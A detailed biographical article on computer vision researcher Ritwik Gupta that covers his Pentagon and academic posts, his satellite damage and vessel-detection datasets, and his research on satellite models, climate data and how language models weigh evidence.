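# Ritwik Gupta: a career in defense-related AI, computer vision and AI policy

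## What posts has Ritwik Gupta held, and what do they do now?

Ritwik Gupta is a computer vision researcher and an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, College Park. Computer vision is artificial intelligence (AI) that extracts information from images. Much of Gupta's work applies it to satellite images, such as estimating which buildings an earthquake has damaged. He also writes on AI policy, especially on "dual-use" AI, which serves both civilian and military purposes. Before Maryland, he worked at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple and earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. During the doctorate he also worked at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military use, and for a time he advised the U.S. Department of Justice.

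### The Maryland appointment

Gupta announced the Maryland job on his personal web page, *Ritwik Gupta*, in June 2025 and gave fall 2026 as the start. A University of Maryland (2026) news release of February 26 put the start in the summer, and the computer science department's faculty profile, the University of Maryland's *Ritwik Gupta*, gives July. All three sources describe a future start. The first dated sign that he had arrived is from August 27, when the department introduced its incoming graduate students to research on campus. The University of Maryland's *UMD CS Organizes 2026 Research Day* (2026) calls him "Assistant Professor Ritwik Gupta", without describing him as "joining", and mentions his talk on disaster analysis.

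Gupta belongs to the computer science department and is also one of five scholars in the first group of core faculty at the Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute at Maryland (AIM), the university's hub for AI work across departments. The other four come from philosophy, bioengineering, public health, and government and politics. Core faculty do research and teach in AIM's degree programs. In the February release, the University of Maryland said Gupta's work combines computer vision, machine learning and physics-based modeling to address problems in climate science, humanitarian response and national security.

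The University of Maryland's *Grad Visit Day*, a faculty list for prospective students that predates his arrival, lists his research group as RAGS Lab. He wants students to work on physics-integrated computer vision (models that use known physics as well as training data), multi-robot perception, or technology policy. On a separate page, where the university lists him as an affiliate professor, Gupta also invites engineers to apply to the School of Public Policy's doctoral program and name him as an outside advisor.

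### From Pittsburgh to Berkeley

Gupta earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Pittsburgh in 2017 and went on to work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). SEI is a federally funded research and development center, which Carnegie Mellon runs under a long-term contract with the Defense Department. Its researchers are university employees, but they work largely on problems that matter to the military.

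According to the department profile at Maryland, Gupta led a research lab at Carnegie Mellon on AI for humanitarian assistance and disaster response. The Org's *Ritwik Gupta*, an undated entry on a site that compiles professional profiles, lists his job title as machine learning research scientist, though it deserves less weight than the universities' own accounts. Gupta's collaboration with DIU dates from this period, when he helped build xBD, a satellite-image dataset for assessing building damage. In 2022 came a second joint dataset, xView3, which uses radar images to find fishing vessels that conceal their position.

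At Apple, Gupta worked on real-time machine learning for the Vision Pro, the company's mixed-reality headset. A real-time model in a headset has to run on the device and produce its answer within a small fraction of a second, or the wearer notices the lag. Accounts of his seniority differ slightly. He "led" these efforts according to SatSummit's *Ritwik Gupta*, a speaker biography for a May 2024 conference on satellite data, but "investigated" the subject according to Maryland's profile. Both describe the job as finished, so he had left Apple by the spring of 2024.

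Gupta completed his doctorate in 2025 at Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), the university's artificial intelligence laboratory. SatSummit introduced him as a student of "Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy", and his duties at Berkeley covered both. He led BAIR's climate initiative and held fellowships at several policy centers on campus, including the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab (BRSL), a research group on technology and security. In April 2024 the electrical engineering and computer sciences department gave him its Timothy B. Campbell Innovation Award. That September he launched what he called the AI Frontiers Initiative, to bring evidence about data and actual research trends into debates on governing AI. After the doctorate he stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher until he moved to Maryland. The Maryland department's profile of him, written before July 2026, lists his fellowships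 at BRSL, the Human Rights Center and the Center for Security in Politics as current, but he may since have given some up.

### Work for the Pentagon and the Justice Department

DIU exists because the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing is slow and favors established defense contractors, while much of the technology the military wants now comes from companies that sell mainly to civilians. Its staff look for commercial products that could meet a military need, pay for prototypes and try to move the successful ones into service quickly. The Belfer Center's *Aditi Kumar*, a biography of a former DIU second-in-command, mentions autonomy, AI, machine learning and cybersecurity among the technologies the office buys. Autonomy here means drones, boats and other machines that can navigate or act with little human direction.

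Gupta rose at DIU from deputy technical director for autonomy to technical director, most likely between May 2024 and the end of his doctorate in 2025. Many of the biographies that record this call him a Ph.D. student, so the order of the titles has to be worked out from the biographies' dates. The deputy title appears in *Ritwik Gupta*, an undated contributor page at the online magazine Tech Policy Press. It probably goes back at least to September 2023, when Gupta and BRSL founder Andrew Reddie published an article on export controls there. The earliest firm date for the title is May 2024, when SatSummit used it. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, has its own undated contributor page, also called *Ritwik Gupta*, which lists him as technical director and still a doctoral student.

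It is harder to establish what a technical director for autonomy does day to day, but the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has advertised a related position on the same team, and the listing, *Chief Technology Officer, Autonomy Initiatives*, gives some idea of the work. That officer decides what capabilities and performance DIU should demand of its main autonomy projects, leads the technical strategy for making autonomous systems work together across the armed services, and represents the team in meetings with the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct U.S. military operations. The projects include Replicator, a program the Pentagon announced in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within about two years. Gupta's duties may have been narrower, but a technical director on such a team would plausibly have also worked on what the machines must be able to do and whether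 a vendor's product can do it.

By May 2024, Gupta had gone on detail to the Justice Department as an advisor on AI and AI policy, according to SatSummit. Lawfare gave him the same title at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which is part of the department, so the two descriptions almost certainly refer to one assignment. It seems to have ended by January 2026, when his personal page listed only Maryland and DIU under his name. The Org also lists it as a past job.

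In federal employment, a detail is a temporary loan of an employee to another office, after which the employee returns to the original job. The word suggests that Gupta had a formal federal position at DIU from which the government could lend him, and was not simply a consultant. None of his biographies describes the arrangement that let him combine this position with a place at a university, but federal law allows several. An agency can hire someone part time. It can also appoint a "special government employee", who is expected to work no more than 130 days in a year and is subject to somewhat lighter ethics rules. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university can also lend a staff member to an agency and keep that person's job open. Graduate research assistants are not eligible for these loans, so one is unlikely to explain his doctoral years, though a professor could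 use this arrangement. Universities commonly allow faculty about a day a week of outside work if they disclose it.

It is uncertain whether Gupta still works for DIU. The latest evidence that he does is a copy of his personal page stored in January 2026, which lists him as technical director for autonomy. The page may already have been out of date, since its newest news item is from June 2025. Maryland's pages don't mention DIU, but this is weak evidence that he has left, because they already didn't mention it in February 2026, a month after the copy was stored. DIU has also changed since then. In a 2026 speaker biography of another DIU official, Defense One, a news outlet on military affairs, listed the office's portfolios as Autonomous Warfare, Kill Web and 10x, so Gupta's post may have been renamed or given to someone else.

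### Writing on defense policy from inside the Pentagon

For at least two years, Gupta published arguments about national security policy while working at the Defense Department. This is a potential conflict of interest because his employer had a stake in the subject, but it is not evidence that the department influenced anything he wrote.

Gupta has disclosed his DIU post in some places and not in others. His Tech Policy Press biography names it and adds that he does not speak officially for the Pentagon or the federal government. Such disclaimers are routine, and federal ethics rules generally require one when an employee's official title accompanies an article in a scholarly journal. Two of his research papers omit the post and list only Berkeley affiliations. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) studies how Chinese companies cope with American restrictions on chip exports, and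 *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticizes rules that judge the danger of an AI system by the computing power used to build it. The second paper includes a positionality statement, a note on the background that may color authors' judgment. In it, Gupta and Reddie describe themselves as U.S.-based researchers working on AI, policy and national security, and warn that this background can lead to a state-centered view of security. They do not mention Gupta's DIU post.

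Both papers do acknowledge Defense Department money. They state that the authors, as part of their affiliation with Berkeley, received support from the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department, the Founders Pledge Fund and BAIR's industrial alliance program, through which companies contribute to the laboratory. The 2024 paper adds the Ford Foundation, and the 2026 paper the House Fund. The list in the earlier paper ends in "and/or", and neither paper specifies which author received which funds or whether any of the money paid for the paper itself. Research support is also separate from a job at DIU, so acknowledging it does not disclose the job.

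DIU does not write or enforce export controls, which are the Commerce Department's job, so Gupta was not judging his own office's work. He and Reddie also criticize both administrations, Biden's for building its controls around computing power and Trump's for turning them into a bargain over industrial advantage. There is still some overlap of interest. The paper argues that small, specialized military systems, such as software that recognizes targets for a cheap drone, deserve more attention than large language models, and such systems are close to what DIU's autonomy team is meant to buy. One of the tests it proposes for them would use xView, a collection of satellite images that DIU helped to produce.

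The concern applies less to the factual side of the work. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues used code that the Chinese company Tencent had publicly released, and they linked to preserved copies so that anyone can repeat the analysis. Readers cannot check the policy recommendations in the same way, because these depend on a judgment about which military uses of AI matter most. Gupta's position at DIU gave him both firsthand knowledge of that question and a stake in it.

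## What did Gupta build with Carnegie Mellon and the Defense Innovation Unit?

Gupta built the building-damage dataset xBD with colleagues at SEI and DIU, and it became the basis of the xView2 competition. He and DIU later worked with the nonprofit Global Fishing Watch on a radar dataset, xView3-SAR.

xBD was a response to a practical problem. After a disaster, relief agencies need to know which buildings are damaged, and how badly, before they can decide where to send people and supplies. They usually send inspectors within 24 to 48 hours. In a 2020 interview for AFCEA's *Detecting Change With Artificial Intelligence*, an article from a military communications association, Gupta pointed out that inspectors may have to work among live fires and fallen power lines. Analysts can study aerial or satellite images instead, but this takes many hours. Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019), in *xBD*,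 the paper that accompanied the dataset, reported that many analysis centers were so short of time that they marked buildings only as "damaged" or "undamaged".

### How the team made xBD

xBD pairs images of the same place before and after a disaster. Most of the images came from a program that the satellite company Maxar uses to release pictures of major disasters. The team wanted each pixel to cover less than 0.8 meters of ground, because the signs of damage are often small.

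Staff first searched the images for damaged areas, and kept some of the undamaged surroundings so that models would also be trained on intact buildings. Annotators then outlined every visible building in the image taken before the disaster, since a disaster can change a building's shape or remove it. The team laid these outlines over the image taken afterward, and annotators gave each building a damage level.

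The agencies had no common scale for this last step. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had one for hurricanes and earthquakes, while California's fire department, CAL FIRE, judged burnt houses by another. With advice from both, as well as from NASA and the California Air National Guard, the team devised the four-level Joint Damage Scale:

| Level | Signs in the image | Buildings in xBD |
|---|---|---|
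| 0, no damage | No sign of water, burns, or structural or roof damage | 313,033 |
| 1, minor damage | Partial burning, cracks, missing roof parts, water around the building, or lava nearby | 36,860 |
| 2, major damage | Partial collapse of a wall or roof, water or mud around the building, or lava reaching it | 29,904 |
| 3, destroyed | Scorched, collapsed, covered by water or mud, or gone | 31,560 |

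Experts from the Air National Guard, NASA and FEMA checked random samples of the labels, found about 2–3% of them wrong and corrected those. This low error rate measures how well the labels match the images, which don't always show a building's real condition. In a preliminary report, *Creating xBD* (2019), Gupta, Goodman and colleagues called satellite assessment "a proxy for the real task" of judging on the ground whether a building still functions.

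In its preliminary report, the team expected about 700,000 building annotations across 5,000 square kilometers. The release had 850,736 across 45,362 square kilometers, from 19 disasters. The buildings in the table, plus 14,011 that annotators could not classify, total 425,368, exactly half of 850,736, so the team seems to have counted each building twice, once in each image of a pair. The published area is too large for the released images. At 0.8 meters per pixel, 11,034 pairs of 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images would cover at most about 7,400 square kilometers. The published area may refer to the full satellite scenes from which the team cut the images.

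Gupta was the principal investigator at SEI and first author on both papers. Richard Hosfelt, Sandra Sajeev, Eric Heim and Matthew Gaston also worked on xBD at SEI, and Howie Choset worked on it elsewhere at Carnegie Mellon. Bryce Goodman and Nirav Patel managed the project for DIU. Another collaborator, Jigar Doshi, was at CrowdAI, which built the annotation tool.

### The baseline model and the xView2 challenge

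To show how hard the task was, Gupta and his co-authors published a simple baseline model. One neural network found the buildings, and another judged the damage from the later image alone. They measured the results with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

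F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. For major damage, the baseline had a precision of 0.73 but a recall of 0.0047, so it found fewer than one in 200 of these buildings. Its F1 for that category was 0.009. This failure would not show up in accuracy alone, because a program that labeled every building undamaged would be right about 75% of the time. The baseline's F1 was 0.66 for undamaged buildings, 0.14 for minor damage and 0.47 for destroyed buildings. Its overall weighted F1 was 0.2654.

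The middle levels are hard to tell apart partly because they overlap on the scale, where water around a building can mean either minor or major damage. In *xFBD*, Melamed, Johnson and colleagues (2022) also found buildings labeled "minor damage" that looked no different from their undamaged neighbors. When they retrained one of the best xView2 models, it scored 0.60 on minor damage and 0.74 on major damage. After they merged the four levels into two, the scores were 0.94 for the lower level and 0.82 for the higher one.

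DIU ran the xView2 competition in late 2019. Entrants had to mark every pixel as background or as part of a building with one of the four damage levels. Khvedchenya and Gabruseva (2021), in *Fully convolutional Siamese neural networks for buildings damage assessment from satellite images*, give the scoring rule:

Score = 0.3 × F1 for finding buildings + 0.7 × F1 for damage

The top entry scored 0.866 for finding buildings and 0.778 for assessing damage, according to *ICHEC Uses AI to Aid Disaster Recovery* by Moran, an entrant from Ireland's supercomputing center. Weighted at 30% and 70%, those scores give 0.804, which differs from the published 0.805 only because of rounding.

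*Building Disaster Damage Assessment in Satellite Imagery with Multi-Temporal Fusion* (Weber and Kan, 2020) shows that the baseline's 0.2654 is the same kind of score. The damage part is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the four damage levels, so one very low F1 score lowers it sharply. The baseline's damage score was only 0.034, so almost all of its overall score came from finding buildings. Much of the later improvement came from comparing the two images. Weber and Kan passed both through the same network before combining the results. This approach, along with smaller image crops and a single model for both tasks, raised their damage score from 0.41 to 0.68.

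The winner thus scored about three times as high as the baseline, or 203% higher. The Defense Innovation Unit's *xView Challenge Series* puts the improvement at 266%, which doesn't fit the published scores. The page also cites an "80% damage assessment success rate". This is probably the 0.805 score, which does not mean that the model judged 80% of buildings correctly.

Models could also score highly without judging buildings one by one. Melamed and colleagues spliced a single damaged building into an otherwise undamaged scene from the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia, and tested the top five xView2 models on thousands of such composites. None scored above 0.11 on destroyed buildings. The models had largely learned to label whole neighborhoods, which works for a flood but can miss a single house that collapses in an earthquake. The model the team examined most closely also scored zero on real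 examples of isolated damage, which suggests that its failure wasn't just due to unrealistic composites.

### Finding vessels with xView3-SAR

Many ships broadcast their position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Some are not required to, and others switch off the transmitter to fish illegally; both are known as "dark" vessels. Ordinary satellite cameras cannot detect them at night or through cloud, but synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can, because it sends out microwaves and records the echoes. A ship usually appears in a SAR image as a few bright pixels, and rocks and oil platforms can look much the same.

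*xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of 991 radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, mainly of European and West African waters. The average image is 29,400 by 24,400 pixels, with pixels spaced 10 meters apart. The dataset covers 43.2 million square kilometers and has 243,018 labeled objects. By the team's count, it contains 1,400 gigapixels, compared with 12 for the next-largest radar dataset of ships.

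The labels came from two sources. Software from Global Fishing Watch detected objects and matched them with AIS records, and trained workers marked objects by eye in 437 images. Both sources contributed to 39.1% of the labels, the workers alone to 33.4% and the software alone to 27.5%. The workers could mark dark vessels, which have no AIS record, but they often couldn't tell whether a vessel was a fishing boat, so the team took that information from AIS data. The competition therefore tested the recognition of fishing boats on vessels that broadcast AIS signals, although its purpose was to find vessels that don't.

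The competition ran from August to November 2021 and had five tasks: detect objects, detect them close to shore, separate vessels from fixed structures, separate fishing boats from other vessels, and estimate length. The scoring rule multiplied general detection by a combination of the rest:

Score = detection × (1 + near-shore + vessel + fishing + length) / 5

The winner's score was 0.770 × (1 + 0.531 + 0.939 + 0.843 + 0.697) / 5 = 0.618. The organizers' reference model, meant as a starting point rather than a strong competitor, scored 0.190. The winner's weakest result, 0.531, was for detection near the shore, where all the leading models struggled with rocks and stray echoes. Models had to process a full image within 15 minutes on one graphics processor, so that agencies with modest computers could use them. The winning model took about 13 minutes. Eugene Khvedchenya, known online as "BloodAxe",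 submitted it, and his xView2 entry had also placed near the top.

Gupta shared first authorship with Fernando Paolo of Global Fishing Watch and Tsu-ting Tim Lin of the company Cambrio, and was the corresponding author. He listed DIU and Berkeley as his affiliations. His DIU email address included "ctr", the Defense Department's usual tag for contractors, so he was probably not yet a federal employee in 2022. Goodman and Patel took part again, as did Jared Dunnmon, whom ExecutiveBiz identifies as the director of DIU's AI and machine learning portfolio. The paper lists no Carnegie Mellon affiliation, although AFCEA had reported in 2020 that SEI was helping to plan the competition. The Defense Department, the Coast Guard and a U.S. maritime intelligence office were among the funders. Their interest reflects the dual civilian and military use of vessel detection, which Gupta discusses in his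 policy writing.

### Did anyone use the models?

DIU states that agencies used the top xView2 models during the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020, but the evidence for this is thin. Moran, a competitor rather than a user, wrote during the fires only that responding agencies were testing models from the challenge.

According to AFCEA, the developers spent eight months turning the most accurate winning model and the fastest one into a working prototype. Gupta said in the interview that they had used it in the United States to give agencies preliminary damage assessments for several California wildfires and for Hurricanes Laura, Delta and Zeta. DIU lists FEMA and CAL FIRE among the end users. The named events make the claim credible, but the evidence for it comes from Gupta and DIU themselves.

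The best-documented case is the earthquake that struck Turkey and Syria in February 2023. Robinson, Gupta and colleagues (2023) worked with AFAD, Turkey's disaster agency, and estimated in *Turkey Earthquake Report* that 3,849 buildings in four cities were damaged or destroyed. Planet, a satellite company that took part, also describes the assessment as help for AFAD. The model was a network that a team led by Microsoft had trained on xBD and then adjusted with newly labeled images from each city, not one of the xView2 winners.

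Atishay Abbhi, a disaster specialist at the World Bank and an outside user of the software, said that such an assessment would normally take weeks but now took hours or minutes. His comments appear in IKCEST's *How AI can actually be helpful in disaster response* (2023), a partial repost of an MIT Technology Review article. However, the first usable images arrived three days after the earthquake, and Gupta admitted that first responders were reluctant to trust the software.

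Their caution had some basis. Voelker, Milillo and colleagues (2024), in *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes*, compared the Microsoft-led map with the Turkish government's ground survey and found a correlation of 0.29. A map that human analysts made from satellite images had a correlation of 0.65, so the limits of satellite imagery probably don't fully explain the Microsoft-led map's low correlation, although the two maps did not cover all the same buildings. Field inspectors recorded very heavy damage to the sides of one building, but the model estimated 0% damage.

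*Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) evaluated the model on 38 Turkish hospitals and dialysis centers. The model found three of the seven damaged facilities and wrongly flagged two of the 31 others. The three it found were hospitals whose damage the researchers had identified from satellite images, and the four it missed were dialysis centers that a Turkish medical institute had reported as damaged. Seven is a very small sample, and a Google model also found only three, but a relief agency could not safely treat an unmarked building as intact. The maps were more useful for identifying badly hit neighborhoods. When the researchers averaged the damage over small areas, the model identified five of the seven damaged facilities.

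Paolo and colleagues state that governments and nonprofits were already using tools from xView3 against illegal fishing in 2022. Global Fishing Watch, which works on this problem, co-wrote the paper, so the claim doesn't depend on DIU alone. Prizewinners also had to publish their code, as Global Fishing Watch explained when it announced the results, so any agency could adopt it. But Paolo and colleagues don't support the claim with agency names or a count of vessels caught, so it is evidence of adoption and not of less illegal fishing.

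### How well do models trained on xBD handle new disasters?

The xView2 scores overstate how well a model would do in a new disaster, because the test images came from the same disasters as the training images. A model could therefore score well by learning what a particular town or storm looked like.

Later researchers have measured the difference by keeping whole disasters out of the training data. Shibli, Nascetti and Ban (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment*, did this with xView2 data and four recent general-purpose image models. Average balanced accuracy, which gives each damage class equal weight, fell from 0.807 to 0.638. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) also found that the best model on the original xView2 test did poorly on unseen disasters, while a simpler one held up better.

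Models trained on xBD also do much worse on images from outside the collection. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) found significant drops in performance on images of floods in Pakistan, Hurricane Ida and the Turkish earthquake. The xBD models still generally did better than models trained only on the Pakistani floods, probably because xBD is larger and more varied. This supports the team's decision to include many kinds of disaster, even if 19 events were not enough to prevent the drops.

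Researchers still use xBD as a standard test seven years after its release, and some now use it to study how a model can adapt to a new disaster. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) trains on 14 of the disasters and adapts the model to a new one with 400 labeled examples of damaged buildings. Someone must still find and label those buildings in the first days after a disaster, when analysts have the least time. The team in Turkey also relied on new local labels.

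## What did Gupta's research at Berkeley find?

At Berkeley, Gupta worked mainly on helping AI models interpret satellite images, which differ widely in scale and are often too large for a computer's memory. His two main methods improved performance, but by less than their headline figures suggest. He also contributed to a prize-winning climate dataset and studied whether language models respond to evidence as probability theory requires. The models he tested did so only roughly, because they quickly discounted older evidence.

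SatSummit described the purpose of his research in 2024 as reducing the time, effort and danger that first responders face in disasters and wars. Trevor Darrell, a computer vision professor at Berkeley, co-wrote the three papers below on which Gupta shared first authorship, and was very likely one of his doctoral advisers. The Defense Department helped fund Darrell's group during the satellite work. BAIR's Climate Initiative, which Gupta led, released the code for one of the satellite models. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, also lists him as a member of a group that tests cyclone forecasts.

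### Satellite images of different scales and sizes

One pixel in a satellite image can span from 0.3 meters to a kilometer of ground, so an image of 100 by 100 pixels may show a swimming pool or an area almost as large as Jamaica. Most models are given the pixels but not the distance each one covers. In *Scale-MAE*, Reed, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built a model that takes that distance into account. Gupta shared first authorship with Colorado Reed and Shufan Li, and was the corresponding author.

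Scale-MAE is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns from images without labels. During training, the software cuts each image into patches and hides 75% of them, and the network tries to reconstruct the missing ones. It needs to know where each patch belongs, so the standard method gives every patch a code for its position, made of sine and cosine values. Scale-MAE multiplies the position by the ground distance per pixel:

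sine part of the code = sin[(g / G) × position / 10000^(2i/D)]

Here g is the ground distance per pixel, G is a reference distance of one meter, i numbers the entries in the code, and D is the code's length. A patch at position 10 gets the code for position 3 if each pixel covers 0.3 meters, and the code for position 100 if each covers 10 meters. The network can then distinguish a small area from a large one even when both images have the same number of pixels.

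The team also made the network reconstruct two images: a coarse one with colors and landscapes, and a fine one with edges, roads and building outlines. In a smaller experiment with images at half their normal resolution, the new position code alone raised accuracy from 72.8% to 75.4%. Both changes together raised it to 78.1%.

In the main test, Scale-MAE classified land use in eight datasets at several resolutions. Its average accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 71.5% for ConvMAE and about 68.5% for SatMAE, two earlier models of the same type. The paper reports a lead of 5.6 points over SatMAE, but the figures in its table give 5.4. ConvMAE beat Scale-MAE on one dataset.

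The advantage is less certain when the models are trained further for a particular task. On Functional Map of the World, a large collection of satellite images, Scale-MAE scored 77.9%. SatMAE scored 72.4% when Reed and colleagues retrained it, but its developers had reported 77.8%, which would make the two models almost equal. A test of outlining buildings gives better evidence for the main claim. Scale-MAE's lead over SatMAE grew from 0.9 points at full resolution to 1.7 at half resolution, so it coped better with the change of scale.

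Scale-MAE cannot process an image whose color bands have different resolutions, and the team left radar images for future work. Later models such as AnySat (2024) accept data from several kinds of sensors and at several resolutions.

Very large images are difficult for a standard transformer, the type of network behind most current AI models, because it compares every part of an image with every other part. Doubling an image's width and height gives it four times as many parts, so the comparisons need about 16 times as much memory. Researchers therefore usually shrink large images, which loses detail, or crop them, which loses the surroundings.

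*xT* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides each image into regions and each region into patches. An existing vision network summarizes the regions one batch at a time. A second, lighter network processes the summaries in sequence and connects information from distant regions. Its memory use grows almost in proportion to the length of the sequence. By the paper's calculation, this design let a model draw on 786,432 pixels at once instead of 65,536, which is still less than 5% of an image 4,096 pixels wide and high. Gupta was listed first among the paper's three joint first authors.

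On photographs of reptile species, xT raised accuracy by up to 8.6 points, but part of the gain may come from extra detail, because the xT models received images twice as wide and high as those given to the models they were compared with. When both received images 512 pixels wide, the ordinary model was slightly more accurate, at 67.0% against 65.5%. At 1,024 pixels, xT was ahead, at 68.2% against 67.4%. The larger benefit was speed, as one pass through the training data took 65 minutes instead of 243.

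The team also tried xT on xView3, the radar dataset for finding ships that Gupta had helped to build. The largest gain in overall detection raised the F1 score from 67.8 to 81.2 out of 100. In the same comparison, the score near the shore fell from 50.0 to 47.5, although seeing more of the coastline should have helped. Another version gained 11.6 points near the shore. The paper's statement that xT "always outperforms" the same model without context is true of overall detection but not of detection near the shore. The best combined score was 55.1, below the winning score of 61.8 in the 2021 xView3 competition, though the two scores come from different sets of images.

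### Climate simulations and cyclone forecasts

Gupta had a smaller part in ClimSim, a dataset for speeding up climate simulations. Climate models typically cannot represent anything smaller than 80 to 200 kilometers across, but simulating cloud formation accurately requires a resolution of 100 meters or finer. Simulating the whole planet at that resolution would take about a million times more computing power. Some models instead run a small cloud simulation inside each column of the atmosphere, which improves accuracy but still takes a lot of computing power. ClimSim provides examples for training a neural network to replace that inner simulation.

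Yu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *ClimSim-Online*, describe the data and an extended version of the project. Gupta is eighth of 47 authors. The team ran a climate simulator for ten simulated years and recorded the state of every column before and after the detailed calculation, at intervals of 20 minutes:

21,600 columns × 72 time steps per day × 3,650 days ≈ 5.7 billion examples

In the standard version, each example has 124 input numbers, such as temperatures and incoming sunlight, and 128 output numbers, such as the resulting changes in heat and moisture. Researchers train models on the first eight years of data and test them on the last two.

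A network that does well on these stored examples may still fail inside a climate model. Its errors alter the simulated weather, which becomes its input at the next step, so small errors can grow until the simulation breaks down. ClimSim-Online includes software for putting a trained network into a climate simulator and comparing the resulting climate with the original simulator's. When the paper appeared, such hybrid simulations were not yet stable enough for routine use. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a $50,000 competition on the data science site Kaggle to make progress on this problem. Gupta is the 12th author and lists a Maryland affiliation.

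The original ClimSim paper won the best paper award in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. It is probably Gupta's most prominent academic honor, but he shares it with a large team that he did not lead. On his personal page, Gupta also lists a best paper nomination for Scale-MAE at the 2023 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) and an award for reviewing papers for CVPR 2025, another major computer vision conference.

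His role was again smaller in a 2026 project on tropical cyclones, where he is 14th of 16 authors and is credited only for writing. *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and physics-based forecasts of 2023 storms up to five days ahead. The AI models predicted storms' paths well. Google DeepMind's GenCast performed about as well as a trusted European physics-based model.

Predicting a storm's strength was harder. Most of the AI models learned from reconstructed weather records that understate the intensity of cyclones. For the first days of a forecast, many models did worse than simply assuming that the wind speed would stay the same. Most also had little or no ability to predict rapid intensification, an increase in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, which is common in the most destructive storms. The two best were a DeepMind model specialized for cyclones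 and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with a second model correcting its output.

These rankings need some caution because the models were not judged on the same cases. The team measured each model's errors only where that model had produced a forecast that matched a real storm, and only one, the European AIFS, did so for more than half of the cases.

### How language models use evidence

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow Bayes' rule when they do this, combining the examples with their prior assumptions in the right proportion. Gupta was again listed first among three co-first authors.

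The team used coin flips because the correct answer is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model's starting assumption is worth α heads and β tails, and that it then sees k heads in n flips. Its estimate of the chance of heads should be:

estimate = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

A model with a starting assumption equivalent to 7 heads and 3 tails would first estimate the probability of heads as 7/10, or 0.70. After 20 heads in 100 flips, its estimate should fall to (7 + 20) / (10 + 100), or about 0.25. The starting assumption still raises the estimate, since the flips alone would give 0.20.

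A starting estimate of 0.70 for heads is realistic, because every model in the study leaned toward heads. Models without instruction training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different figure. Showing the models example flips worked better than stating the probability. Three flips improved their estimates significantly, but even 100 did not bring them fully to the correct probability. Larger models were not more accurate, and in one family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest generally did worse than the smaller ones.

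In another experiment, the team switched coins halfway through. The first 50 flips came from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the next 50 from one with a 25% chance. Someone who believed that the coin had never changed would count all 100 flips equally and finish near 0.50. The models adapted faster than that. The team described their behavior with a discount, γ, that shrinks the old evidence before each new flip:

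α ← γα + 1 if the flip is heads, otherwise γα

β ← γβ + 1 if the flip is tails, otherwise γβ

If γ is 1, all flips count equally. If it is lower, the newest flip eventually makes up 1 − γ of the estimate. The table gives the fitted γ for the three models that the team tested both with and without instruction training, with the newest flip's share in parentheses.

| Model | γ without instruction training | γ with instruction training |
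|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 (51%) | 0.31 (69%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 (12%) | 0.47 (53%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 (31%) | 0.91 (9%) |

These values weaken the claim in the paper's title. Gupta and colleagues write of a "slight discount factor", but the instruction-trained Llama model based more than half of its estimate on the latest flip. If the same discount applied to the steady coin with 20 heads in 100 flips, the model's estimate would be above 0.53 after any flip of heads and below 0.47 after any flip of tails, rather than settling near 0.25. A good Bayesian who expected the coin to change would also discount older flips, but this model discounted them very heavily. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that instruction training generally makes models discount older flips more heavily, but it did so only for Gemma and Llama, not for Mistral.

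The method requires the exact probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, so the team could test only open-weight models. These were all small by current standards, and the results may not apply to the leading systems. Researchers have continued to test models with coin flips. *BayesBench* (2026) includes tests that present the flips one message at a time, as in a conversation.

Gupta's more recent work also examines how models use evidence, but in images. *Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Gupta is the last of its five authors, a position that often indicates a supervising role. The team asked models the same questions in open form, as yes/no questions and as multiple choice. Of the questions that models had answered correctly in open form, three families of models got more than 15% wrong in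 at least one of the other forms. The team did not count questions that models failed in open form but passed in the other forms, so this figure does not show how much worse models do overall on yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

The team traced part of the problem to attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of the input influences the output. On one test, about 19% of the attention went to the object being asked about when the questions were open, compared with about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. When the researchers shifted attention back to the object, accuracy rose by about 1.3 points on that test and by 2.0 to 2.9 points on one that required finer detail. Attention therefore affects the answers, but these gains look too small to support the paper's claim that it is the "principal cause" of the inconsistency. In the coin experiments, the amount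 of attention a model gave to a group of flips barely correlated with the quality of its estimate.

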